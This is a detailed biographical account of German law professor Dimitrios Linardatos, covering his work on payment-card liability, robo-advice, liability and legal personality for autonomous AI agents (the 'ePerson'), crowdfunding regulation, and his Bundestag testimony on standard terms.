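# Dimitrios Linardatos: career and work on civil law and artificial intelligence

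## Legal training, law firm practice and the turn to AI, 2005 to 2021

Dimitrios Linardatos is a scholar of German civil law who works on banking, digital markets and who is responsible for what autonomous software does. Linardatos has held the chair of civil law, law of digitalisation and business law at Saarland University in Saarbrücken since April 2023.

In German usage, civil law covers dealings between private parties, including contracts, property and compensation for harm. Most of its rules are in the Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, or BGB), in force since 1900. When something goes wrong, a lawyer applying the code usually has to settle two things. The first is attribution (Zurechnung), the legal step by which an act, a declaration or a harm counts as belonging to a particular person. If a decorator's employee floods a customer's flat, the customer has a contract only with the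 decorator, but under section 278 BGB the employee's carelessness counts as the decorator's own. The second is the legal ground for making that person pay. This is normally fault, meaning intent or negligence. Strict liability does not require fault, so the keeper of a car owes compensation to people the car injures even if nobody drove badly.

This scheme is hard to apply to machines. Wendehorst (2020), in *Ist der Roboter haftbar?*, starts from the point that legal rules address human beings. Companies are not a real exception, since humans act for them, but the law treats a machine as a thing. A thing cannot be negligent, so section 278, as worded, does not cover a decorating robot that floods the flat. Linardatos came to this problem after several years of writing about bank cards and transfers.

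### Marburg and Munich

According to his short CV at Saarland University, Linardatos studied law at the University of Marburg from 2005 to 2010, when he passed the first state examination. This exam concludes the university stage of German legal education and consists mostly of long written solutions to hypothetical cases in civil, criminal and public law.

The next stage is a legal clerkship (Referendariat), about two years of paid practical training in courts, public authorities and law firms. It ends with the second state examination, which qualifies those who pass to become judges or attorneys. Linardatos did his clerkship at the Marburg Regional Court from 2012 to 2014, including a period at Deutsche Bank in Frankfurt, and passed the second examination in 2014.

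Linardatos also worked in Marburg from 2010 to 2013 as a research assistant to the law professors Sonja Meier and Ralph Backhaus. In 2010 and 2011 he taught courses for hemmer, a commercial exam-preparation company. In 2013, midway through his clerkship, he completed a doctorate at LMU Munich under Lars Klöhn. The doctorate is a research degree that German lawyers do not need to practise.

The dissertation, *Das Haftungssystem im bargeldlosen Zahlungsverkehr nach Umsetzung der Zahlungsdiensterichtlinie*, deals with liability in cashless payments after Germany implemented the first Payment Services Directive. Nomos published the 522-page book in 2013.

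### Who pays when a thief uses the card

The European Union adopted that directive in 2007, and Germany added its civil law provisions to the BGB with effect from 31 October 2009. The new sections apply to transfers, direct debits and card payments, and include rules on how the bank and customer divide losses from unauthorised payments.

Suppose a pickpocket steals a purse with a debit card in it at noon and, twenty minutes later, withdraws €800 from a cash machine with the correct PIN. The cardholder notices at two o'clock and calls the bank, but the bank fails to block the card before the thief takes another €300 at three. The law described below is the law as it stood in 2013.

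The holder consented to neither withdrawal. Under section 675u BGB the bank therefore has no claim to the €1,100 and must put the money back into the account without delay. So the loss starts with the bank. Section 675v then gives the bank a claim of its own against the holder, and the size of that claim depends on how the holder behaved:

- For a payment with a stolen card the holder owes up to €150, even without any fault. This is a small, capped piece of strict liability inside the law of contract.
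- If the holder was grossly negligent, for instance by keeping the PIN on a slip of paper in the purse, the cap falls away and the holder owes the full €800.
- The €300 that left the account after the telephone call stays with the bank in either case, unless the holder was party to a fraud.

The holder thus loses €150 or €800, depending on a slip of paper that only the thief has seen, so the dispute is mainly about proof. Under section 675w the bank must prove that its system checked the card and the PIN, that it recorded and booked the withdrawal properly and that no malfunction interfered. The transaction record alone does not necessarily prove that the holder consented or was grossly negligent.

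In 2004 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, allowed banks to rely on prima facie evidence (Anscheinsbeweis). If a thief uses the right PIN shortly after stealing a card, experience supports the conclusion that the holder kept the PIN with the card. The holder can rebut this by showing a serious possibility that something else happened, for example that the thief had watched the holder type the PIN. In 2011 the court narrowed the rule by requiring the bank to prove first that the machine had read the original card and not a copy.

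Lawyers disagreed about how much room section 675w had left for this shortcut. Linardatos contributed a case note on a July 2012 judgment of the Düsseldorf Court of Appeal about unauthorised cash withdrawals and, in 2017, an article in the *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift*, a weekly that most German lawyers see. The article's title translates as "Of prima facie evidence in payment services law and misguided legislators".

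The law has since become more favourable to customers. Germany has applied the second Payment Services Directive to these questions since 13 January 2018. It caps the holder's liability at €50, and the holder owes nothing if they could not have noticed the theft before the payment. A bank that alleges fraud or gross negligence must also provide supporting evidence beyond the transaction record. Today the holder in the example would lose €50 or nothing on the first withdrawal, but still €800 if the bank could prove that the slip of paper existed.

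### Hengeler Mueller and the way back

From 2014 to 2016 Linardatos was an associate at Hengeler Mueller in Düsseldorf, one of the large German commercial law firms, working on competition law, company law and internal investigations. In an internal investigation, a company hires lawyers to find out whether its own people have broken the law. Linardatos's *Vortragsliste* (2020), a selection of talks, lists a joint appearance with two other attorneys at the University of Düsseldorf in June 2016 on the lawyer's role in such investigations. One of their examples was "Dieselgate", the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

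Linardatos continued to publish while working as a junior associate. His *Publikationsverzeichnis* of April 2019 lists three articles, six case notes and two book reviews for 2015 alone, most of them on banking law. This was an unusually large output for a junior associate, and it makes his next step look less abrupt.

In 2016 the law professor Carsten Herresthal encouraged Linardatos, then still at the firm, to go into academic work, although the two hardly knew each other. A tip from Herresthal also led Linardatos to Mannheim. Linardatos recounts this in the preface to *Autonome und vernetzte Aktanten im Zivilrecht* (2021) and thanks Herresthal for a "push in the right direction".

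In November 2016 Linardatos joined the University of Mannheim as an Akademischer Rat at Georg Bitter's chair of civil law, banking and capital markets law and insolvency law. The fixed-term post is for scholars working towards the habilitation, the German post-doctoral qualification that is usually based on a second large thesis and traditionally leads to a professorship. Linardatos stayed until September 2021 and from 2020 also taught commercial and capital markets law at the Mannheim Business School.

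Much of Linardatos's work at Mannheim had nothing to do with technology. In 2018, Linardatos and Bitter attacked the Federal Court of Justice's decisions on loan contracts in two pieces, one with the words "end of freedom of contract" in its title.

### From payments to machines

The 2021 preface credits people but does not explain why Linardatos chose artificial intelligence as a subject, so his reasons must be inferred. His publications suggest a fairly continuous path toward it, beginning before his dissertation.

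In 2012 Linardatos commented on a judgment about an eBay account that someone other than its holder had used to offer catering equipment for sale. A bidder wanted to hold the account holder to the deal. The Federal Court of Justice refused, ruling that storing a password carelessly is not enough to make someone else's declaration one's own. A stolen card raises much the same problem, because a computer registers the password or PIN but not who typed it, and a lawyer has to decide afterwards whose act it was. Software that makes the choice itself extends the problem, because it may act without anyone at the keyboard.

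Robo-advisers were the first such software in Linardatos's work. Customers answer online questions about their income, goals and tolerance for losses, and an algorithm uses the answers to choose a portfolio, often of index funds. In *Robo-Advisor im Finanzsektor*, a briefing from the German parliament's office of technology assessment, Jetzke and Bogenstahl (2019) found that the term "robo-adviser" had no settled legal meaning.

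A firm's duties depend on whether its service counts as investment advice. In the legal sense, investment advice is a personal recommendation, and a firm that gives one must check that the product suits the customer. A firm that merely carries out the customer's order has much lighter duties. Linardatos asked in the title of a working paper for a planned handbook whether the robot gives investment advice in the legal sense.

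EU law has been clear since January 2018 that using an automated system does not reduce a firm's responsibility for the suitability check. The rule attributes the system's check to the firm, which works because there is always a licensed firm behind the program.

Linardatos spoke on automated decisions in finance at the Telemedicus summer conference in Berlin on 2 July 2017, and the journal *InTeR* published the talk that December. Linardatos also edited the 577-page handbook *Rechtshandbuch Robo Advice* (2020) and wrote its chapters on the technical and legal foundations and on the classification of robo-advice services. A third chapter, written with the Mannheim professor Jens-Uwe Franck, covers robo-advisers' access to banks' data interfaces.

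In between, Linardatos published *Smart Contracts* (2018), an eight-page article subtitled "some clarifying remarks". A smart contract is a program that carries out a transaction when a condition written into its code is met, often on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly.

The name can be confusing because the program need not be a contract at all. Two parties make a contract by exchanging matching declarations, and the program may only perform what they agreed. What the program does also does not always match what the law would order. For example, a car sold on instalments may have software that blocks the ignition when a payment fails to arrive. The buyer may have had a good reason to withhold the money, such as a broken gearbox, but the software can hardly check more than whether the money has come in. Ordinarily the seller would have to sue, and the buyer would raise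 the defect as a defence. With the software, the buyer cannot start the car and must go to court to have it unblocked.

Linardatos took the topic to Deutsche Bank's legal department in May 2018 and to a European Commission workshop on electronic commerce that October.

### Responsibility and the driving dilemma

Linardatos first used the term "artificial intelligence" in a title that same month. On 11 October 2018 he gave a lecture called "Künstliche Intelligenz und Verantwortung" (artificial intelligence and responsibility) on the opening evening of an insurance law conference in Düsseldorf. Linardatos's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Verantwortung* (2019) is a six-page article of the same name in the business law journal *ZIP*.

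A third version was a talk to lawyers in Bremen in April 2019, and its subtitle lists the areas where Linardatos saw difficulties as company management, dilemma situations and data law. In company management, for example, German law protects directors from liability for a business decision that turns out badly if they could reasonably believe that they were acting on adequate information and for the good of the company. A director who follows a program's recommendation may be unable to reconstruct how the program reached it. Whether that still counts as adequate information is a question about the director's fault, and it arises even if the software works as its maker intended.

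Linardatos expanded his work on dilemma situations into a book, *Dilemmata und der Schleier des Nichtwissens* ("Dilemmas and the Veil of Ignorance"), which Duncker & Humblot published in April 2021. According to its subtitle, the 123-page book offers "solution concepts" for autonomous road traffic.

The standard case is a car that can no longer avoid killing someone. One example, in an article from the Universität Oldenburg, is whether the software may kill an 80-year-old man to save five children. The philosopher Mark Siebel finds it troubling to weigh lives against each other, but is also sceptical of leaving the choice to a random generator. In 2017, an ethics commission of the German transport ministry concluded that no clear rule can settle genuine dilemmas of this kind in advance. It ruled out selecting victims by age or other personal features, but thought that programming cars in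 general to reduce the number of injured people could be defensible.

In the American philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment, the veil of ignorance, people choose the rules of their society without knowing which place in it they will occupy, so nobody can tailor a rule to their own advantage. In the car's case, six people must agree on a rule for the software before they know who will be the one and who will be among the five. If each has an equal chance of every position, each person's risk of death is one in six under a rule that saves the five and five in six under the opposite rule, so anyone who wants to live will choose to save the larger number.

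This reasoning is closer to the economist John Harsanyi's than to Rawls's. Rawls did not let the people behind the veil use such probabilities and had them compare the worst position under each rule. Here the worst position is death under both rules, so the comparison cannot decide between them. The book's title refers to Rawls's veil without committing Linardatos to Rawls's version or Harsanyi's.

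German constitutional law adds an objection that does not depend on the arithmetic. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not treat innocent passengers as a means of saving people on the ground.

Defenders of programming cars to minimise the number of deaths reply that the passengers in the aeroplane are identifiable people whose death the state orders. A programmer, they argue, sets the rule years before anyone knows who will stand in the road, and at that point it lowers the risk for everybody. This reply seems strong for road users who face similar risks, but it is weaker if the rule always disfavours, for example, people who walk alone.

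### The habilitation project takes shape

The Mannheim publication lists roughly date Linardatos's habilitation thesis. In April 2019 the only monograph listed was the dissertation. The *Publikationsverzeichnis* of June 2020 adds the draft of a habilitation thesis of about 500 pages, whose title translates as "Attribution of the behaviour of autonomous systems and structural features of an ePerson". An ePerson, or electronic person, would be an artificial legal person for technical systems, created to concentrate liability.

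A 500-page work on German private law takes more than a few weeks to write, so Linardatos may have begun it before the first mention of it. He had held a post meant for a habilitation since 2016, and in February 2019 he gave a talk in Mannheim on "Artificial Intelligence and Allocation of Liability". He most likely settled on the subject around the turn of 2018 to 2019 and had a draft ready to show by the middle of 2020.

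By November 2020, according to the *Publikationsverzeichnis* of that month, the thesis had grown to about 550 pages and had its final title, *Autonome und vernetzte Aktanten im Zivilrecht*. The subtitle still refers to attribution and the structural features of an electronic person, but the main title replaces "autonomous systems" with "autonomous and networked actants". "Actants" is Linardatos's umbrella term for robots, software agents, bots and systems of several agents, and "networked" brings in harm that arises from the interaction of connected systems. The Mannheim faculty accepted the thesis in the winter semester of 2020/2021, and Linardatos completed the habilitation in April 2021. The printed book runs to 652 pages, according to Linardatos's *Schriftenverzeichnis* of January 2025.

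## The 2021 habilitation thesis on autonomous agents and the electronic person

Georg Bitter supervised the thesis, Oliver Brand wrote the second report, and Carsten Herresthal wrote the third, which Mannheim's rules require. Mohr Siebeck published the book in its private law series Jus Privatum, and a prize from the foundation of the Hamburg law firm Esche Schümann Commichau helped pay for the printing.

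The text reflects the law as of March 2021, so it does not cover the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed on 21 April. Linardatos did take account of a draft regulation on civil liability for AI that the European Parliament put forward in October 2020.

### Savigny and the horseless tram

The book opens with a parable that the jurist G. Schwarz published in 1908. Five philosophers wake after a hundred years, see an electric tram and wonder what pulls it. One imagines a horse, another credits the horses the tram company used to own, and a third thinks the company itself is a living creature that pulls the tram. A passing schoolboy tells them that a force moves every carriage, including the ones with horses in front. Schwarz was mocking jurists who looked for a human being behind every holder of rights. Linardatos applies the story to lawyers who try to fit software into the patterns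 they already know.

Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the most influential German jurist of the nineteenth century, wrote that every individual human being, and only the individual human being, has legal capacity, meaning the ability to hold rights and duties. Linardatos does not think this rules out legal personality for machines. Savigny let the state confer legal personality on corporations. Otto von Gierke, who insisted that associations are real and not invented, also left it to the law to decide which of them hold rights. On this reading, the law ascribes legal personality. Savigny never considered machines, and a strict follower of his would only have to insist that any such status come from the state.

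Gierke also made the best-known objection, that ascribing personality to something that never had a will and never will have one is legal thinking cut off from reality. Linardatos quotes this and replies that he wants a subject without members whose purpose is to channel responsibility and liability, a "one-stop shop" for claims, rather than a person in the moral or philosophical sense. His reply shows that the concept of a person does not rule out an electronic one, but it leaves open whether anybody needs one. That question is harder and takes up most of the book.

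The proposal predated the thesis. Hawighorst's Tübingen dissertation, *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), cites legal articles on the idea from as early as 2004. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a status of electronic person for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots. In his introduction, Linardatos cites an open letter, signed by people across Europe, against any legal status for robots, and a 2020 article in which the law professor Thomas Riehm argued clearly against the ePerson.

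### Contracts that software makes

Linardatos distinguishes three kinds of risk. Autonomy risk arises when a system acts in ways nobody determined in advance. Networking risk is what the word "networked" in his title refers to. Compound risk (Verbundrisiko) arises when people and machines act together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions. The legal sociologist Gunther Teubner had used the same division in 2018.

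Autonomy risk already causes problems when software makes a contract. Suppose a restaurant's ordering program learns from last summer's street festival and orders 400 kilos of butter instead of 40. Nobody at the restaurant chose that number, yet a contract requires a declaration of intent from each side. Some lawyers hold the restaurant to the order because the restaurant started the program. Others treat the program as a messenger, or compare the restaurant to someone who signs a blank sheet and lets another person fill it in.

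Linardatos finds these explanations unbalanced and uses a risk principle to decide whose order it is. In the example, the restaurant could have capped the size of an order, while the wholesaler saw only a number on a screen. The restaurant therefore has to take the butter, or at least is bound by the contract unless it finds a way out.

That leaves most other questions open, and for these Linardatos takes as his model the law of agency, the rules on people who conclude contracts in someone else's name. These rules already cover follow-up questions. Under section 166 BGB, an agent's knowledge generally counts as the principal's, so the model offers a starting point if the program's data showed that the wholesaler's price was a typing error. Linardatos also uses agency law to determine whom a declaration binds, and considers it easier to apply than a theory of "objectified" declarations that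 involves no agent.

He discusses, among other cases, a flight booking dispute that the Federal Court of Justice decided in 2012. A customer had typed "not yet known" into the field for a second passenger's name, and the airline's system processed the booking as if that were a name. The court asked how a human reader would have understood the entry, not how the program handled it. This test is harder to apply when software handles both sides of a transaction and no human reads the messages.

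The BGB contains two obstacles to the agency model. Section 165 allows a person with limited capacity to contract, such as a 16-year-old, to act as an agent. Opponents infer that an agent needs at least that much capacity, and a program has none. Section 179 makes an agent who acts without authority personally liable to the other party, but the other party could recover nothing from a program without assets.

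Linardatos examines both objections and keeps the model. The objection based on section 165 seems weaker. The Civil Code can let minors act as agents because the contract binds the principal and not the minor, and a program doesn't need the protection a minor does. Section 179 leaves a gap, but a small one if the risk principle already binds the user to unexpected orders.

None of this requires an electronic person. In contract law, Linardatos sees room for one only where compound and networking risks are strong or where the legislature wants a new legal subject for economic policy reasons.

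### Section 278 and the responsibility triangle

Under section 278 BGB, a decorator is liable if an employee floods a customer's flat. Whether the same rule applies to machines was already disputed. In 2018 Philipp Hacker, in *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, discussed a cleaning company whose robot knocks over a €500 vase. The vase stands on a table with a tree-shaped base, and the robot's neural network misidentifies the base as a real tree further away. The company chose and maintained the robot carefully, and nobody could have foreseen this particular error.

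The customer would have had to turn to the manufacturer if an ordinary vacuum cleaner had exploded, but the company would have paid if an employee had bumped into the table. Hacker distinguishes cases by the machine's autonomy, applying section 278 by analogy if the robot adapts its behaviour independently and a human rarely or never corrects it. The section does not apply to a system that needs constant supervision, or to a highly autonomous robot that explodes because of bad soldering, since that is an ordinary product risk.

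Linardatos also applies section 278 by analogy. He distinguishes between a machine's general capacity for autonomy and what it was actually doing at the time, and considers the purpose for which the business used it and the surroundings.

His own contribution is the "responsibility triangle" (Verantwortungsdreieck). Its corners are best understood as the maker of the machine, the business that uses it to perform a contract, and the customer. Without section 278, losses from unforeseeable errors would tend to fall on the maker or stay with the customer. But the business knows whether the robot will clean an empty warehouse or a flat full of porcelain, and the maker does not. Linardatos calls this "deployment knowledge" (Einsatzwissen). If an employee can move a vase to a shelf in two minutes, the business can avoid the loss more cheaply than the maker, who would have to train the network on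 every conceivable table. The analogy to section 278 therefore also limits the maker's liability.

A critic could object that robots are not comparable to employees. An employer can sometimes recover money from a careless employee, and that prospect may keep the employee careful, whereas a robot has no money to lose and cannot be deterred this way. Linardatos gives the claim against the helper only minor importance and denies that section 278 requires such human incentives.

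Hacker and Linardatos disagree about how to handle the fault requirement in section 278, since a robot cannot be at fault. Hacker wants functional equivalents of fault and considers two: whether the act would have been careless if the company had done it itself, and whether the robot fell short of technical standards. Linardatos rejects such equivalents as unsuitable. He puts the risk principle on an equal footing with fault within section 278 and uses the contract to determine what the machine should have done.

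The two approaches should lead to different results when a careful human would have made the same mistake. The company is then not liable under Hacker's human comparison, but there is no obvious reason to excuse it under an approach based on risk. Hacker had argued that only the legislature may turn section 278 into liability without fault. This argument also counts against Linardatos's position, unless he is right that the section rests on risk as much as on fault.

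### When the injured person has no contract

Section 278 does nothing for a passer-by, who has no contract with anyone involved. In 2021 the natural defendant was the manufacturer, liable without fault under the Product Liability Act if a defective product injured someone. Linardatos finds four main gaps in that protection, several of which the EU's 2024 directive has since addressed:

- A manufacturer escapes liability for development risks, that is, for defects that the state of science and technology did not allow anyone to detect when the product went on the market.
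- If different companies sell the hardware and the software separately, the injured person has to work out whose part was defective. Linardatos discusses a legal fiction that would supply a final manufacturer as the addressee of claims.
- Data services fall outside a statute written for physical products. He criticises their blanket exclusion and argues from the purpose of the European rules.
- Manufacturers have no duty, independent of fault, to monitor products after sale and upgrade them.

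German authors had proposed borrowing existing rules on employees, children, animals, buildings or cars to govern users' liability, a method Linardatos objects to. He also rejects several popular reasons for making users strictly liable, including the novelty of the danger and the idea that whoever benefits from a machine should be liable for it. Hacker takes a similar view of the second reason, noting that customers also benefit through lower prices.

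Liability rules also affect the amount of activity. Suppose that a robot, even with perfect care, injures someone once in 100,000 trips and causes €50,000 of harm each time. The expected cost is 50 cents per trip. An operator who is liable only for negligence doesn't pay this cost and will run trips that are worth only 20 cents. Strict liability makes the operator pay it.

Linardatos therefore proposes that future legislation include a catch-all rule of strict liability for users. Established regimes, such as the one for car keepers, would take precedence, and the rule would apply mainly to new kinds of technology. It would cover only specific, lasting risks that the people exposed to them cannot avoid. He also considers whether courts could already derive an unwritten rule from existing statutes. Under the usual German doctrine, strict liability exists only where a statute provides for it,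 though he calls this a "supposed" principle.

Hacker, writing about contractual claims, thought that if anyone should be strictly liable, it should be the maker, because the maker has the most influence while developing and calibrating the system. This is a good argument about the safety of each trip, but it is less convincing about the number of trips, which the user decides.

### What the electronic person would add

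If the user is strictly liable, the passer-by has somebody to sue, so the electronic person needs a further justification. Linardatos bases it on the cost of working out who owes what. Compensation only moves money from one party to another, while money spent on experts and lawyers is lost to everyone.

Linardatos borrows from the economist Ronald Coase, who explained in 1937 that firms exist because it is often cheaper to organise work inside one than to negotiate every transaction on the market. A network of six companies contains fifteen pairs that may have to settle accounts with each other. If the ePerson acted as a hub, each company would deal only with it, leaving six relationships. The ePerson would also make it easier for the injured person to prove their case and allow the participants' shares in a common fund to be calculated automatically.

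Linardatos would create an ePerson by combining two ways in which German law already creates legal persons. A limited company comes into existence through registration once its founders meet the statutory conditions, whereas some associations need a grant from the state. An ePerson would have to meet fixed conditions and also be authorised by the state. It would have a register entry, a means of identification and a stated purpose, and would have to meet technical requirements such as robustness and the ability to receive updates.

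Human representatives and administrators would act for the ePerson. The signatories of the open letter had objected that a legal entity needs humans to represent and direct it, and this arrangement largely answers that objection.

The money would come from insurance or from equity. Linardatos leaves the choice to the legislature and allows combinations, but he considers some cost of entry essential because otherwise anyone could register shells with no assets. The book contains a draft statute with rules on both funding methods, on court proceedings and on the attribution of machine behaviour.

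Linardatos also applies the construction to decentralised autonomous organisations, in which strangers pool money under rules written into blockchain software. German lawyers had tried to treat these as partnerships. He thinks this often means inventing a partnership agreement that nobody made, and instead proposes a special legal subject authorised by the state.

### One accident, with and without an ePerson

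In a hypothetical case that is not from the book, a delivery firm runs a pavement robot. One company built the hardware, another sold the navigation software separately, and a third supplies live data about roadworks. The data arrive 40 minutes late, so the software relies on an old map. The sensors detect a barrier late, and the robot swerves into a pedestrian, who suffers €40,000 of harm even though each component worked within its specification.

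Under the law of 2021 the pedestrian has four possible defendants and no easy one:

- The hardware maker can show that brakes and sensors worked as promised.
- The software maker can argue that software sold without a device is not a product, and that the program responded sensibly to the data it had.
- The data supplier provides a service, so the pedestrian has to prove negligence.
- The delivery firm maintained the robot properly. The robot is also too slow for the strict liability of car keepers, which does not cover vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres an hour.

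Under Linardatos's catch-all rule, if the robot meets the rule's conditions, the pedestrian can claim the €40,000 from the delivery firm without proving negligence. The firm must then try to recover part of it from the other three companies. If the expert reports for that dispute cost €30,000, the companies spend a sum equal to three quarters of the damages on deciding who pays them.

With an ePerson, the pedestrian reads a registration number off the robot and claims against the fund. The pedestrian only has to prove that this robot caused the injury. The companies have agreed in advance how to share the damages. Of €40,000, the hardware maker might bear 20 per cent (€8,000), the software maker 40 per cent (€16,000), the data supplier 30 per cent (€12,000) and the delivery firm 10 per cent (€4,000). If the robot's records show that data repeatedly arrive late, the supplier's share rises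 the following year so that careful companies do not subsidise careless ones.

The pedestrian benefits mostly from the strict liability rule. The ePerson mainly makes it less expensive for the companies to settle liability among themselves, though it also helps the pedestrian if the operator is insolvent or hard to identify. The case for the ePerson depends on how often accidents have several causes that are expensive to untangle, and on whether running a register, a fund and representatives costs less than the litigation they replace.

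The arrangement also carries the risk that the fund will be too small to cover the loss. If it held only €25,000 and the ePerson were the sole debtor, as a limited company normally is, the pedestrian would lose €15,000 while four solvent companies kept their money. Linardatos insists that the ePerson is not a means of shielding individuals from liability. For that to hold here, the law would have to let the pedestrian claim the remainder from somebody outside the fund. Unless the minimum funding were generous, the dispute over causes would then return in the cases with the largest losses.

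### Critics and alternatives

Some critics reject the whole approach. In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, Auer (2019) argued that partial legal capacity for software agents is neither necessary nor suitable for dealing with their risks, and she objected to false anthropomorphism. She wrote two years before the thesis appeared and was criticizing Teubner, who wanted to give such agents a limited legal status. Her objection to anthropomorphism applies less to Linardatos, who explicitly does not base his case on human-like qualities, but her objection that legal capacity is unnecessary applies fully to him.

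Jann Maatz and Finn Haberkost (2023) published a doctrinal and philosophical critique of full or partial legal capacity for "artificially intelligent actants" in civil law. Teubner also uses the word "actants", so it does not show that they were targeting Linardatos in particular. Maatz is not necessarily defending a private law for humans alone, since he wrote with Malte-Christian Gruber in 2025 on "non-human subjects of attribution".

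Beckers and Teubner offer the most developed alternative in *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, where they propose three liability regimes instead of one new legal person. They apply principal-agent liability to autonomous software agents, so the user is liable for an agent much as for a human helper. Where people and AI systems work closely together, the network is liable. For interconnected systems, which they call swarms, a fund compensates the victims.

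The pavement robot could fall under the last heading, and a fund would again compensate the pedestrian. Linardatos's version adds a legal person that owns the fund and can make contracts and be sued. This is useful if the system does business in its own name. If the fund only needs to compensate people the system injures, a claims office would probably be enough to run it.

Hawighorst is closer to Linardatos than to these critics. Like him, she works with autonomy and networking risk and treats legal personality as something the legislature ascribes. Her dissertation examines cultural, moral and practical reasons for granting it to AI systems, and she does not regard the danger of abuse as a decisive objection. Among the advantages she considers, a single status could avoid a patchwork of separate solutions. Linardatos accepts much of this patchwork. He applies agency law to contracts, section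 278 to helpers and a catch-all rule to users, and keeps the electronic person for cases that these rules handle only at great expense.

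## Liechtenstein, the Saarland chair and work on financial law since 2021

After nearly five years in Mannheim, Linardatos moved to Vaduz in September 2021 as stand-in professor (Vertretungsprofessor) of banking and financial market law at the University of Liechtenstein. A stand-in professor fills a post that has no permanent holder, and many German scholars work as one for a few semesters between the habilitation and a chair of their own. Linardatos was a stand-in professor until March 2023.

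In August 2022 Viadrina European University in Frankfurt an der Oder offered him a professorship of civil law and law of digitalisation. He declined it, according to his CV at Saarland University. In Germany, a committee interviews the applicants and ranks the best, and the university makes an offer, called a Ruf ("call"), to the first on the list. The candidate then negotiates salary, staff and budget before deciding.

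Linardatos took up the Saarland chair in April 2023. Like his Viadrina post, it is a W3 professorship, the highest of the three pay grades for German professors. The two posts had almost the same title, but the Saarland title adds business law. According to Viadrina's *Chair of Civil Law and Digitalisation*, Ann-Marie Kaulbach took up the professorship there on 1 June 2023.

Linardatos still held the Saarland chair in January 2026, when the university advertised for a half-time research assistant there. In the advertisement, *Wissenschaftliche Mitarbeiterin/Wissenschaftlicher Mitarbeiter (m/w/d)*, the university describes the chair's research as centred on the data and financial economy, a field that EU legislation is reshaping, with direct effects on general civil law. The assistant helps to prepare lectures, teaches tutorials, marks papers and may write a doctorate. Linardatos has also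 written a 54-page guide for students on the set form that answers in German law exams are expected to follow.

Less of this work is about AI than one might expect from the thesis. Linardatos's January 2025 publication list has 112 entries, and judging by their titles, only about two dozen deal with AI, robo-advice or autonomous systems. The count is a rough measure, since an entry may be a long book or a two-page note. None of the 28 case notes is about AI.

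### Crowdfunding as platform law

In the open-access book *Crowdfunding und Plattformregulierung* (2023), which they finished in Vaduz in December 2022, Linardatos and Patrick Raschner explain why crowdfunding is attractive to platforms. Platforms carry none of the credit risk, their costs are about a third of a traditional bank's, and they can charge 5 to 10 per cent of the sum raised. If a brewery that cannot get a bank loan borrows €300,000 for new tanks, €500 each from 600 people, the platform can earn €15,000 to €30,000, even if the brewery later fails. The book opens with a warning from the essayist Nassim Taleb about advisers who face no penalty for their advice.

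EU rules for these platforms have applied since November 2021, with a transitional period that the European Commission extended to November 2023. A platform must have a licence, check the businesses it lists and test whether inexperienced investors understand the risk. Those investors also get four days to change their minds.

Linardatos and Raschner consider these rules largely platform law, although the EU drafted them in the style of banking and securities regulation. The rules displace the usual licensing provisions and cover activities that are not necessarily financial services in the classic sense. A platform selects the projects, organises the flow of information and supplies the contracts. It also has to act as a gatekeeper, because investors can hardly judge a brewery's figures themselves, and if they cannot tell good projects from bad ones, the good ones may leave the market.

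Linardatos and Raschner argue that applying the principles of financial market law mechanically to platforms leads to inconsistencies, and much of the book is about resolving them. One of the smaller ones arises when a platform manages a portfolio of loans for an investor. The German text of the regulation wrongly suggests that the investor exercises the discretion. They treat this as a translation error and assign the discretion to the platform.

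Subordinated loans (Nachrangdarlehen), which matter particularly in Germany, are a larger problem. The borrower repays them only from future profits or from assets that exceed its debts. If the brewery collapses with €100,000 in assets and owes its suppliers €100,000, ordinary lenders would share the assets with the suppliers and recover €125 of each €500, while subordinated lenders would recover nothing.

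The regulation covers only loans that the borrower has an "unconditional" duty to repay. The legislators deliberately added that word, which was not in the Commission's draft. Linardatos and Raschner therefore follow the prevailing view that subordinated loans fall outside the regulation. They regret this result but do not think interpretation can change it. People who make these riskier loans thus depend on national rules for protection.

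A brewery that borrowed directly from the public used to risk needing a banking licence, so platforms had a bank make the loan and pass parts of the claim on to investors. The regulation now permits direct loans without such a licence. Linardatos and Raschner argue that it also covers the older arrangement, though this is also disputed.

Liechtenstein belongs to the European Economic Area and needed an implementing act of its own. Linardatos submitted comments on the government's draft.

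### The Bundestag hearing on standard terms

The regulation leaves much of the law on liability for misleading investor information to the member states. Germany returned to that subject in 2023 with the Future Financing Act (Zukunftsfinanzierungsgesetz), a bill to make it easier for companies to raise capital. The Bundestag's Finance Committee heard experts on 11 October. According to the verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 62. Sitzung* (2023), the crowdfunding association complained that only one of the 66 platforms with the new EU licence was based in Germany, and partly blamed the liability rules.

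Linardatos spoke about a different part of the bill, a new section 310(1a) BGB on standard terms. The Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2023) shows that the SPD proposed him. The SPD led the government that had drafted the bill, but Linardatos opposed the new section.

German courts refuse to enforce standard terms that unreasonably disadvantage the other side, even between businesses. A small payment firm can therefore sign a bank's long contract without having a lawyer check every clause, because an unfair cap on the bank's liability, for example, would be void. The bill removed this review for many contracts between financial firms. The Bundestag's Finance Committee said the aim was greater legal certainty, especially for parties that follow international standards.

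Linardatos knew the subject well, as at least ten of his case notes concern clauses in the terms of banks and building societies. In his *Stellungnahme* (2023), the written statement for the hearing, he argued that the exemption would save money for firms that write the terms and cost money for firms that have to accept them. Nobody had data on which effect was larger, and the government's own explanatory notes left open whether there would be a net gain. The lack of data is a good reason for caution, but it gives weaker support to his remark at the hearing that the exemption would tend to drive costs up, since that claim needs the same data.

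He was most critical of including small financial firms in the exemption. The government had reasoned that supervised firms help to write the international standard contracts and do not need protection. Linardatos replied that small firms play no role in the Loan Market Association, which publishes standard loan contracts, and that a firm's bargaining position cannot be inferred from its supervisory licence. He thought the exemption largely unnecessary for central securities depositories and the European Central Bank, because courts do not review terms that merely follow the law.

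He also feared that businesses outside finance might see the exemption as the first step towards a general one. Another risk, which the federal judge Christian Grüneberg had warned about, was that courts could fall back on the general duty of good faith in section 242 BGB when a contract departed from the standard. Companies would then face an erratic test instead of a fairly well-known one.

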